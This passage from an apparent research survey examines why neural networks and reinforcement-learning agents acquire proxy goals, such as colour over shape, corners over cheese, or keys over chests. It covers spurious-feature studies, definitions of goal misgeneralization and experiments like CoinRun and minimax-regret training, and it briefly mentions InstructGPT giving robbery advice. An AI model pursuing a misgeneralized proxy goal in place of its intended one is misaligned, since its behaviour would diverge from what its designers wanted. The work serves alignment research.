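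Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues separate representation from behaviour more directly, because their networks have a separate output for each feature. The share of internal activity due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard one. Shifting the internal activity along the direction that represented the easy feature reversed the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the hard one unchanged. A smaller shift along the hard feature's direction was enough to reverse the answers about the hard feature, and it left those about the easy one unchanged. A feature can therefore account for most of a network's activity without affecting an answer that depends on something else.

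The link between early learning and strong representation had exceptions. ResNets trained to report colour, texture and shape learned colour most easily but represented shape most strongly. Image networks without residual connections (links that let activity bypass layers) represented colour most strongly. Simple networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, ended up representing the harder feature slightly more strongly.

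### Changing the answers without removing the feature

If a network represents both features, changing how the last layer combines them may be enough to change its behaviour. Last-layer retraining is based on this idea. It keeps the earlier layers and fits a new last layer to data in which the features agree only half the time.

Vasudeva and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks that had been trained on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle from 0.81% to 71.04% for networks trained with SGD, and from 14.17% to 84.66% for those trained with Adam. Before retraining, the SGD networks had answered almost entirely by the digit on their worst combination, yet their earlier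 layers contained much of the information needed to recognize the vehicle.

In the Boolean experiments, retraining worked mainly by cutting the connections from the spurious neurons. For the products of four and ten inputs, the average last-layer weight of the spurious neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the average for the core neurons fell from 1.53 to 0.57. Retraining helped most early in training, when the network had begun to represent the core feature but hardly used it.

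With limited data, retraining the last layer only partly reverses the harm done by a spurious feature. On the harder pair of staircases, with 60,000 examples, a network trained without a spurious correlation reached a core correlation of 0.76. A network trained at λ = 0.9 reached 0.56, and retraining its last layer raised this only to 0.62. On a harder version of the two-part pictures, the corresponding figures were 0.70, 0.375 and 0.55. Evidently the spurious feature had also affected the earlier layers, which learned the core feature less well.

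Pezeshki and colleagues instead use spectral decoupling, which penalizes the square of the network's output during training. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so some error remains on every example and other features continue to receive a gradient.

One test of spectral decoupling used a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the label on 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. A network trained on grey images, which had no colour to rely on, reached 73.0%. When the digits were removed and only the colours were left, the ordinary network and the one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour and followed it when nothing else was available. But when the digit was visible too, the network trained with spectral decoupling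 usually relied on its shape.

This is a clear case of an early feature that stays in the network but no longer controls its predictions. It is weaker evidence about why the ordinary network failed. The researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of training labels, while colour predicted about 85%. Relying on colour would therefore give lower training error even if the network learned both features at the same moment. The researchers also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, so someone who didn't know which feature was spurious might do worse.

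### When the features never disagree

The maze agent is in the position of a network with λ = 1, because colour and shape always agree in its training. A head start should matter most here. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a linearized network and finds that the spurious feature grows faster at first if

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength,

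where α measures how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.9, the spurious feature must be at least 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. At α = 1, any advantage is enough.

The Boolean experiments suggest that a lower Fourier degree gives such an advantage, but other properties do too. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the main experiments, each of two features was a single number spread across 100 inputs by fixed weights, so both had order 1. The researchers varied availability by making one feature larger. Networks could rely too much on the larger feature even when it was right 85% of the time and the smaller one 90%, and deeper networks did so more.

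They found the same in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the bigger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue. Both clues were colours, so interaction order can't explain the preference. In the mazes, an agent might rely more on a large patterned wall than on a small red cross in front of it because the wall is bigger, if the wall's pattern also predicted reward.

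Linear networks showed little of this bias. Neither feature was always right in these experiments, so errors remained that could correct an imbalance between them. In the earlier calculation with colour and shape, both features were perfect, so no such errors remained and the imbalance lasted even in a linear network. In practice, availability and predictivity also aren't independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

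Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on images with two equally predictive features tended to represent one more strongly, usually the one that was easier to read from the network before training. This supports a link between how easily a feature is learned and how strongly the trained network represents it, but doesn't show that learning it earlier is the cause.

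Networks don't always rely entirely on a simple feature, even when it predicts the label perfectly. Vasudeva and colleagues added a patch of two by two pixels to pictures of digits, coloured red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2. They then swapped the colours for the test. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, but networks trained with SGD scored 66.6% and those trained with Adam scored 86%. Always choosing the class containing 1 and 2 would score about two thirds if the digits were equally common, so only Adam's result clearly shows that the networks based most answers on the digits. The patch was also tiny, which made it harder to detect than its simplicity suggests.

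Isolating the effect of timing would require teaching a network the complex feature first, then training it on data where both features always agree. The nearest evidence comes from Qiu and colleagues, who trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on data with spurious correlations. These networks stayed much closer to the core feature, even at high λ. On Waterbirds, networks that started from random weights failed to learn the birds at all. But pretraining on ImageNet also makes complex features more available, so these results don't show whether the benefit came from learning the feature earlier or from the feature being easier to learn.

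Premise 3 usually holds for a network's representations, which tend to keep some trace of an early feature. How much they keep depends on the optimizer, the architecture and how well the feature still predicts the label. The premise holds for behaviour only when counterexamples are absent or too rare to matter before training ends. A few blue crosses and red rings in the training mazes could change what a network's answers depend on, while leaving its ability to detect red intact.

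## What it means for a goal to have an interaction order

In the experiments on spurious features, researchers built each feature from known inputs, so they knew its order. Researchers don't build an agent's goal this way, so to test premise 2, that proxy goals are lower in order than intended goals, they must decide what the agent's goal is and which function of which inputs represents it.

### Goal misgeneralization defined

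Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a test environment. Either the agent pursues some reward function R, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d for choosing moves. The probability of the path under each explanation is a weighted average over candidates:

p(path | agent) = sum over R of p(path | R) × prior(R)

p(path | device) = sum over d of p(path | d) × prior(d)

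Goal misgeneralization occurs if the test reward is low and the paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

They calculated both probabilities in a small grid maze, with one possible reward function for each accessible square. One policy kept going to the square where the goal had been in training. Its path was more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation (negative log probabilities of 14.1 and 30, where lower means more probable), so this was goal misgeneralization. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its path was less probable under the agent explanation (72) than under the device explanation (69), so its low reward was a capability failure.

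Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. In the test situation, the system must be capable of the intended task, fail to do it, and do some other task well. "Capable" means that a little extra training or a suitable prompt would get the system to do the intended task. Langosco and colleagues don't require this capability. If an agent can't see blue and a little training wouldn't help, its trip to the red ring is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition but a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

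*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a stricter definition, which requires the agent to act optimally for the training reward during training and for the proxy elsewhere. Few real agents do either. The paper also defines training as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies in every training environment.

A wrongly specified reward can produce the same behaviour as a misgeneralized goal. Suppose the designers want an agent to go to crosses, but their rule rewards going to anything red. An agent that goes to the red ring then gets the full reward. If the rule rewards only crosses, the agent gets no reward for going to the ring. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two cases by scoring the test behaviour with the training reward.

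That score isn't always available. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example, because OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. If those raters would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the problem was the reward.

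### When a behaviour counts as a goal

Neither Langosco's definition nor Shah's requires the agent to represent its goal internally. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19.

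This measure depends on which situations the agent faces. In mazes where every cross is red and nothing else is red, the agent has the same score for pursuing red things as for pursuing crosses.

It also depends on which goals are allowed. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, its behaviour can be predicted perfectly by assuming that its goal is to perform exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by measuring goals over variables that exclude the agent's own actions. They mention penalizing complex goals as an alternative, but that would undermine a test of premise 2, because researchers who credit an agent with the simplest goal that predicts its behaviour will tend to find simple goals whatever the agent learned. The prior over reward functions in Langosco's definition could have the same effect. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness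 in AI Systems* (2024) instead measures whether a policy is close to optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. This also restricts the goals that researchers can find.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because a goal can always be specified more finely. For example, a tennis player who wants to win may want to win by a certain margin. In the mazes, the agent's goal could be crosses, red crosses, or red crosses in mazes that contain nothing green. All of these goals fit the training data, but they have different orders because each condition adds a variable.

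This is a good reason not to speak of *the* order of an agent's goal. It is less of a problem when comparing two goals that researchers have specified in advance, because anyone can count how often the agent goes to the blue cross or the red ring.

### Reward, policy and internal features

Once researchers have specified a goal, they can assign it an order at three levels.

The first is the reward as a function of the environment's state. In Langosco's grid maze, the state consists of the agent's row and column and the goal's row and column. Reaching the goal depends on all four numbers together, while reaching a fixed corner depends only on the agent's row and column. At this level, "go to the corner" is a lower-order proxy for "go to the goal". However, redness and crosses have the same order if the state lists each object's colour and shape as single variables.

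The interaction order of a policy, as a function of pixels, can differ from that of its goal. The best move depends on where the agent is, where its target is, and which walls lie between them. Even an agent that heads for a fixed corner has to find a way around the walls, so its policy can involve interactions among many parts of the picture. Most of these interactions concern navigation and would be much the same for any target. Pursuing crosses instead of red things changes only how the agent recognizes its target. To recognize a cross, it must relate the pixels of the shape to one another.

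We can also treat the policy as a function of the network's internal features, and its order then depends on which layer's features we use. In the agents that Brown and Young trained, four layers turn the picture into 512 numbers, and the score for each move is a weighted sum of those numbers. The scores therefore have order 1 as a function of the 512 numbers, for every goal the agent could learn. The same scores may have a high order as a function of the features at earlier layers.

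Parts of one agent can also have different goals. Many agents contain a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game where the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, but when they made the wall permeable, the policy moved through it and continued right.

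### The red-cross calculation

A small calculation shows how much the choice of level matters. Suppose every object is red (x₁ = +1) or blue (x₁ = −1) and has two strokes. Let x₂ be +1 if the first stroke slants left and −1 if it slants right, and let x₃ be +1 if the second slants right and −1 if it slants left. The product x₂x₃ is +1 if the strokes form a cross and −1 if they are parallel, so the shape can't be identified from either stroke alone.

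In training, every cross is red and every parallel pair is blue, so x₁ = x₂x₃. The network learns to give red crosses a score of +1 and blue parallel pairs a score of −1, and the agent approaches objects with positive scores. Every mixture

a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂x₃

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of a. For a blue cross, the mixture gives −a + (1 − a) = 1 − 2a. A red parallel pair gets the opposite score, 2a − 1. The agent therefore prefers the red pair if a is above ½ and the blue cross if a is below ½.

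Under the min-degree rule, networks learn the function with the least weight on high-degree terms. The mixture has weight (1 − a)² at degree 2, which is zero only when a = 1, so the rule predicts an agent that pursues colour alone and gives the blue cross a score of −1. Real networks follow the rule only approximately, but the agent would have the same preference for any a above ½.

Now suppose an earlier layer already detects crosses and supplies the result as a single variable, s = x₂x₃. The mixture becomes

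a·x₁ + (1 − a)·s,

and both goals have degree 1. The total weight is a² + (1 − a)², which is 1 for pure colour or pure shape but only ½ when a = ½. The rule now predicts an equal mixture. This matches an example from Abbe and colleagues, in which two inputs are always equal in training and the min-degree interpolator uses both. The blue cross and the red pair each score 0, which leaves the agent undecided.

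A different set of internal features can reverse the original prediction, just as changing the inputs changed the order of exclusive-or. Suppose the later layers receive the shape variable s and a variable m that is +1 when colour and shape agree and −1 when they don't. Shape then has degree 1 and colour, which equals s × m, has degree 2, so the rule predicts a pure shape goal. However, a network is unlikely to learn m before it learns colour.

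Feature strength matters too. Suppose the cross detector's output is twice as strong as the colour signal. By the calculation used earlier for gradient starvation, gradient descent on a weighted sum, starting from zero, then gives shape four times as much influence as colour.

| What the later layers receive | Colour's share, a | Score of blue cross | Score of red parallel pair |
|---|---|---|---|
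| Colour and two separate strokes | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Colour and a cross detector | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Colour and a cross detector twice as strong | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Cross detector and colour–shape agreement | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The same training data can therefore produce any of these agents, depending on which features the network already has. A network previously trained on photographs may well have a strong detector for crosses, while one that starts from random parameters has to learn one.

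The calculation also requires objects of both kinds in training. If the agent only sees red crosses, the target score is always +1, and the min-degree interpolator is the constant function. The rule then predicts that the agent will pursue every object, whatever its colour or shape.

### Whether proxies are lower in order

One general reason to expect premise 2 to hold is that a goal that ignores a condition that never changes during training fits just as well with one variable fewer. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world fixed. One of their agents had to collect apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. It trained in short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept favouring shields after the monsters were gone. The intended policy depends on whether monsters are present, a variable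 that the proxy "prefer shields" leaves out.

This reason doesn't apply when the proxy replaces one feature with another, as colour replaces shape, because the two may have the same order. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the agent learned to collect keys even when it had more than it needed. Keys and chests are both objects in a maze, so recognizing one doesn't obviously require higher-order interactions than recognizing the other. The reward for chests does have the extra condition that the agent must be holding a key. But the researchers suggest instead that the agent prefers keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests.

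Some proxies are close to fixed behaviours, which have order 0 because they ignore the input. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example arithmetic dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables that the model had to ask about. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, whatever the expression was. The agent that kept moving right in the coin game is similar.

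These proxies are clearly lower in order than the intended goals, but it is less clear that they are goals. A rule that ignores its input is the clearest example of a device rather than an agent. The coin agent appears to pursue something only because it avoids enemies and obstacles on its way, which requires responding to what it sees, so only its preferred direction has order 0.

The definitions may also make premise 2 look better supported than it is. An agent that pursues only red crosses has a higher-order goal than one that pursues any cross. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the first agent has nothing to pursue and may wander. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the same problem with a cheese-seeking mouse, whose behaviour in a maze without cheese is indistinguishable from random movement. Researchers would probably record the wandering as a capability failure. Proxies with few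 conditions are easier to notice because more test environments contain something that satisfies them.

### What a fair test must measure

For a fair test, researchers have to specify the order of both candidate goals before training, using one definition of order and one set of inputs. Otherwise they can explain any result. If the agent prefers red things, they can say that redness is the lower-order goal in pixels. If it prefers crosses, they can say that the network had a strong cross detector and that both goals had order 1.

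For an agent built on a pretrained network, researchers can examine the network's internal features before training it on the task, and define a goal's interaction order in terms of those features. A network that starts from random parameters develops its features and its goal together, so before training, researchers can define the order only in terms of pixels or the state. The order in pixels may be a poor guide to what the network learns easily.

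The test should also reverse the roles of the features. In one version, the colour goal would depend on a single variable and the shape goal on the product of two strokes. In the other, the shape goal would depend on one stroke and the colour goal on whether an object's two patches of colour match. If interaction order matters, agents should tend to follow colour in the first version and shape in the second. An agent that follows shape in both has a preference that order doesn't explain. The objects should be equally large and common in both versions, and neither goal should be sparser than the other, since any of these differences can make one goal easier to learn.

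The agent's behaviour shows which goal it has learned only where the goals conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls an environment "non-distinguishing" if every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. All the training mazes should be non-distinguishing, because even a few conflicts can change what the agent learns. In the test mazes, pursuing the proxy should reduce the agent's intended reward. A maze with only a red ring doesn't meet this condition, because there is no cross to miss and the agent loses no reward by going to the ring. A maze with only a blue cross isn't enough either, because an agent that seeks red things has no reason to avoid the cross and may reach it by accident.

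Each test maze should therefore contain both objects, with neither blocking the way to the other and neither consistently closer to the agent. Researchers should also check that a little extra training makes the agent seek blue crosses, so that they don't mistake an inability to find them for a preference. They should separately count the trials in which the agent reaches neither object, since these may indicate a narrower goal, such as one that requires both the colour and the shape.

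## Reinforcement learning experiments on which goal is acquired

No published study appears to measure both the interaction order of two candidate goals and which goal the same agents acquire. The nearest work is *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), which divides the credit for an agent's behaviour among individual inputs, and *SimBa*, which measures the complexity of an agent's network by frequency. Experiments on goal misgeneralization can therefore test interaction order only indirectly. For each experiment, we can work out which candidate goal has the lower order, in terms of pixels or of variables such as an object's position, and check whether the agents acquired it.

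### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues used modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In one game, CoinRun, the agent started on the left and got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end.

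A preference for low orders predicts this, because moving right doesn't depend on where the coin is. But the agent didn't ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin less often than the researchers estimated an agent that couldn't see it would. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misses. If lower-order goals were harder to train away, moving right, which has order 0, should have been among the hardest.

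The critic in this game assigned high value to being next to the end wall, while the policy kept moving right. The policy went through the permeable wall all 114 times it got there, and across 950 images the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. A policy can move right without using any visual input, but a critic needs some visible sign that reward is near, and the wall is a large one. The lowest-order solution therefore differs between the two, so a prediction about "the agent's goal" has to specify whether it concerns the policy or the critic.

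In a maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to the corner. This also fits a preference for low-order interactions, since the corner goal doesn't depend on the cheese's position. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at different spots in a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

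Interaction order does not clearly predict which goal an agent will acquire in the game with keys and chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. Pursuing the pictures does fit a preference for low-order interactions, because an agent that pursues anything that looks like a key checks one fewer condition than an agent that also considers where the key is.

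The best apparent evidence that interaction order affects which goal an agent acquires was that the agent preferred colour, the lower-order feature in pixels, to shape. After training on yellow lines, it chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

### One colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred colour to shape. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler five-by-five maze with pure colours and no dead ends. The first agent they trained in it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so invisible lines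 can't be the whole explanation.

They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated reaching the same object 80% of the time as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

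The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. A picture arrives as three grids of numbers, called the red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
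| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. Similarly, an agent that uses the red channel can't see a green line. On black backgrounds, the agents divided about evenly between favouring red lines and green ones, though many had no strong preference. Agents' preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the choice of channel is arbitrary and explains much of the apparent preference for colour.

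Interaction order predicts part of this result. Recognizing yellow as people see it requires at least two channels, and agents often used only one when one was enough. But whether an agent used the red or the green channel depended on the random seed, and interaction order can't predict this because both channels have the same order.

The result also shows that some agents had learned about shape. A yellow gem and a green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that uses only that channel and prefers the line must be responding to its shape. There is similar evidence from a further 512 agents, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line. These agents were tested with a white gem, which matched the training line's colour, and a yellow line, which matched its shape but was missing from the blue channel. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred the gem while navigating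 well. If the order of interactions between pixels had decided which goal the agents acquired, most of them should have preferred the gem.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that the choice between them was "often inexplicable". The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues on each occasion. If so, the agent's overall goal has a higher order than any of the separate goals, because it also depends on those features. Shah and colleagues also saw a mixture in their shield-collecting agent, which took too many shields once the monsters were gone, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have taken.

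### Agents trained on one object and then another

Brown and Young tested far more combinations of features. They trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second object, one of the eight that were red or black. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted three million steps. They trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

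The tests added green objects and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran the agent in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score, as chess organizations do for players. The chance of choosing object A over object B is

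1/(1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400)),

so an object with a 100-point advantage wins 64% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over all 298 agents and leaving out near-ties. Training did nothing to require this consistency, since most of the 108 main agents' experience, like that of every agent trained without a second object, was of one object at a time.

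The scores go against the min-degree rule, which predicts that an agent trained on one kind of object will pursue every object. Agents ignored most objects, and the average object's score was lower than the score for reaching nothing. This doesn't conclusively refute the rule, because an agent also has to tell its goal from the walls and floor, which may require learning something about the goal's colour or shape.

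Agents usually favoured shape over colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the least influential colour. The maze walls were also black, so colour couldn't distinguish a black goal from a wall, and agents trained on black goals relied on shape.

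When early goals survived the second stage of training, nothing in that stage discouraged them. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds, but the new mazes contained no blue diamonds that could draw it away from the red cross.

Earlier goals also blocked new ones. An agent that first learned to pursue a red object of another shape and then trained on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This resembles gradient starvation, since the agent could already find the new goal by its colour. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences substantially, but this effect appeared only when the two goals shared a feature.

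### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables, one for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the agent goes to an object by itself with probability

eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

The method simulates each training stage by adjusting the hidden variables to make the agent more likely to reach that stage's goal. A small bonus for randomness stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Each stage starts from the variables at the end of the previous one.

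In a stage where A is the only object, training changes the value of any other object B by

(1.43 − old value of A) × K(A, B)/K(A, A),

where K measures how much training on one object's features affects another's. The number 1.43 comes from the fitted size of the randomness bonus. It is the value at which training stops, when the simulated agent reaches its goal 81% of the time. The formula accounts for both effects of earlier training. If A and B have no overlap, K(A, B) is zero and B keeps its old value. If the agent already values A because of a feature it learned earlier, the first factor is small and the agent learns little about A's other feature.

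The researchers fitted 57 parameters to all 298 agents together. The fit gives each feature a strength, which measures how readily agents learn to value it. The strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black.

Based on these fitted numbers, an agent trained on red crosses that then meets a blue cross and a red ring should go to the blue cross 58% of the time, the red ring 9% of the time and neither 33% of the time. The predicted preference is much weaker for an agent trained on red diamonds. When it meets a blue diamond and a red ring, it should go to the diamond 33% of the time and the ring 25% of the time.

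Brown and Young compared the full method with simpler and more complex versions. The loss measures how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 |
| The same, with values for pairs of features | 0.161 |
| All stages, as if simultaneous | 0.153 |
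| Full method | 0.151 |
| Best colour and shape values for each agent | 0.125 |
| Best separate score for each object and agent | 0.092 |

The last two rows use each agent's observed choices, so they are limits rather than predictions. They are also the closest these experiments come to measuring a goal's interaction order. Adding a colour value and a shape value allows no interaction between the two, while a separate score for each object allows any interaction. The sum achieves 88% of the separate scores' improvement over equal chances. Part of that comes from knowing how often an agent reaches either object, and the separate scores may fit some noise. Even so, the agents seem mainly to have valued redness and cross shapes separately.

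If the inputs are colour and shape, the agents' goals were therefore mostly of order 1, as a preference for low orders predicts. But this preference then can't predict whether colour or shape will matter more. If the inputs are pixels, the preference makes the wrong prediction for crosses.

### Why shape won here and colour won earlier

Brown and Young attribute the strength of shape to a built-in bias of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. Other experiments suggest that training contributes a lot. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained small networks to classify objects by shape or by colour. Those trained on colour could handle new colours about as soon as familiar ones, which the researchers attribute to a network needing to find only a single pixel of the right colour. Those trained on shape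 took longer to generalize.

*Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) tested whether an agent takes a new word to refer to an object's shape or its colour. An agent that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words favoured colour. Only an agent taught 20 shape words and no colour words clearly favoured shape.

The images also differed. Langosco and colleagues' mazes could be 25 squares across, and the agent received them at 64 by 64 pixels, so a square could be less than three pixels wide, too small to show much shape. Brown and Young's squares were always 16 pixels wide. Their network's first layer applies eight-by-eight-pixel filters at four-pixel intervals, so a cross always lines up with the filters in the same way, and a single filter can cover the middle of the cross, where its strokes meet. This may make a cross nearly as easy to detect as a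 colour, even though it involves more pixels.

Picture size doesn't explain everything, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's squares were about 13 pixels wide and most of their agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. The gem kept both of the training goal's colour channels, while the red line kept only one. A green line gave a different result, so the original finding depended partly on the colours tested.

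"Colour" and "shape" may be the wrong categories for describing what agents prefer. Among Brown and Young's features, the cross was two and a half times as strong as the diamond, and red and blue were between them. A test with the diamond as the only shape might have suggested that agents prefer colour. No experiment has varied the picture size, the network and the objects one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

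### How rarely the goals come apart

In most of these experiments, the training environments gave the agent no reason to prefer the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines training in which a few environments do give the agent a reason. A policy's regret in a maze is the difference between the reward it gets and the most that any policy could get there.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training mazes separate the proxy from the intended goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each separating maze and nothing in the others, so its average regret is at most α. The paper's first theorem follows from this. If training can end with any policy within ε of the best average reward, and α is at most ε, then it can end with a policy that pursues the proxy. With ε = 0.01,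 for example, one separating maze in a hundred isn't enough to rule the proxy out. If pursuing the proxy loses more than C in each separating maze, and these make up a share β of the mazes in deployment, the policy's average regret there is greater than βC.

The theorem shows only that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Other factors must determine which of the acceptable policies the agent learns, and interaction order could be one of them.

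The second theorem concerns minimax regret training, in which an adversary chooses the mazes where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to reduce it. The policy can see which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in all of them. A policy within ε of the best possible result therefore has regret of at most ε in every maze, including those that separate the goals. This bound holds whatever the network's inductive bias, so a low-order proxy would have no advantage. But the bound requires an adversary that can find the separating mazes and a reward that is correct in them.

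The researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid games, varying the share of separating mazes in the training set from 0% to 100%. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first game and usually on a dish in the second. The third game was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% separating mazes to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game.

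Interaction order would predict the difference between the corner and the dish. Going to the cheese or the dish depends on an object's position, while going to the corner does not. But the other results don't fit this prediction. Keys and chests needed as many separating mazes as the corner game, without a clear difference in order, and CoinRun needed only about 2%, although its proxy had order 0.

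Minimax regret training usually worked with fewer separating mazes. The adversary in the simpler method could only replay mazes that had already appeared, so the method worked less well when separating mazes were very rare. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to mazes. When ACCEL was given the highest possible reward in each maze, it prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games, even with one separating maze in 100,000.

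In practice, the adversary has to estimate the highest possible reward, and ACCEL usually uses the agent's best score so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The separating mazes had few chests, so the agent rarely scored high in them by chance, and the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

### Simple goals that training replaces

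*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents' behaviour throughout training in a simplified version of the corner game. The agent moved in an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest.

The agents typically went through three phases. They first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever they were. They then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they went straight to the cheese.

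If the inputs are the row and column of the agent and of the cheese, the interaction order of these policies seems to rise with each phase. The first policy does not depend on any of these inputs, so it has order 0. The second depends mostly on the agent's position, and the cheese matters only when it is directly above the agent or directly to its left. The third compares the two positions everywhere. This is the best evidence from reinforcement learning that low-order goals come first, though the orders are inferred from descriptions of the behaviour, not measured in the networks.

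Elliott and colleagues measured the local learning coefficient, which is higher when the parameters must be set more precisely to keep regret low. Over 25 runs, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. No one has shown that it rises with interaction order in general, so this is evidence that the policies learned first are simple in the sense of having a low coefficient, but not necessarily in the sense of relying on low-order interactions.

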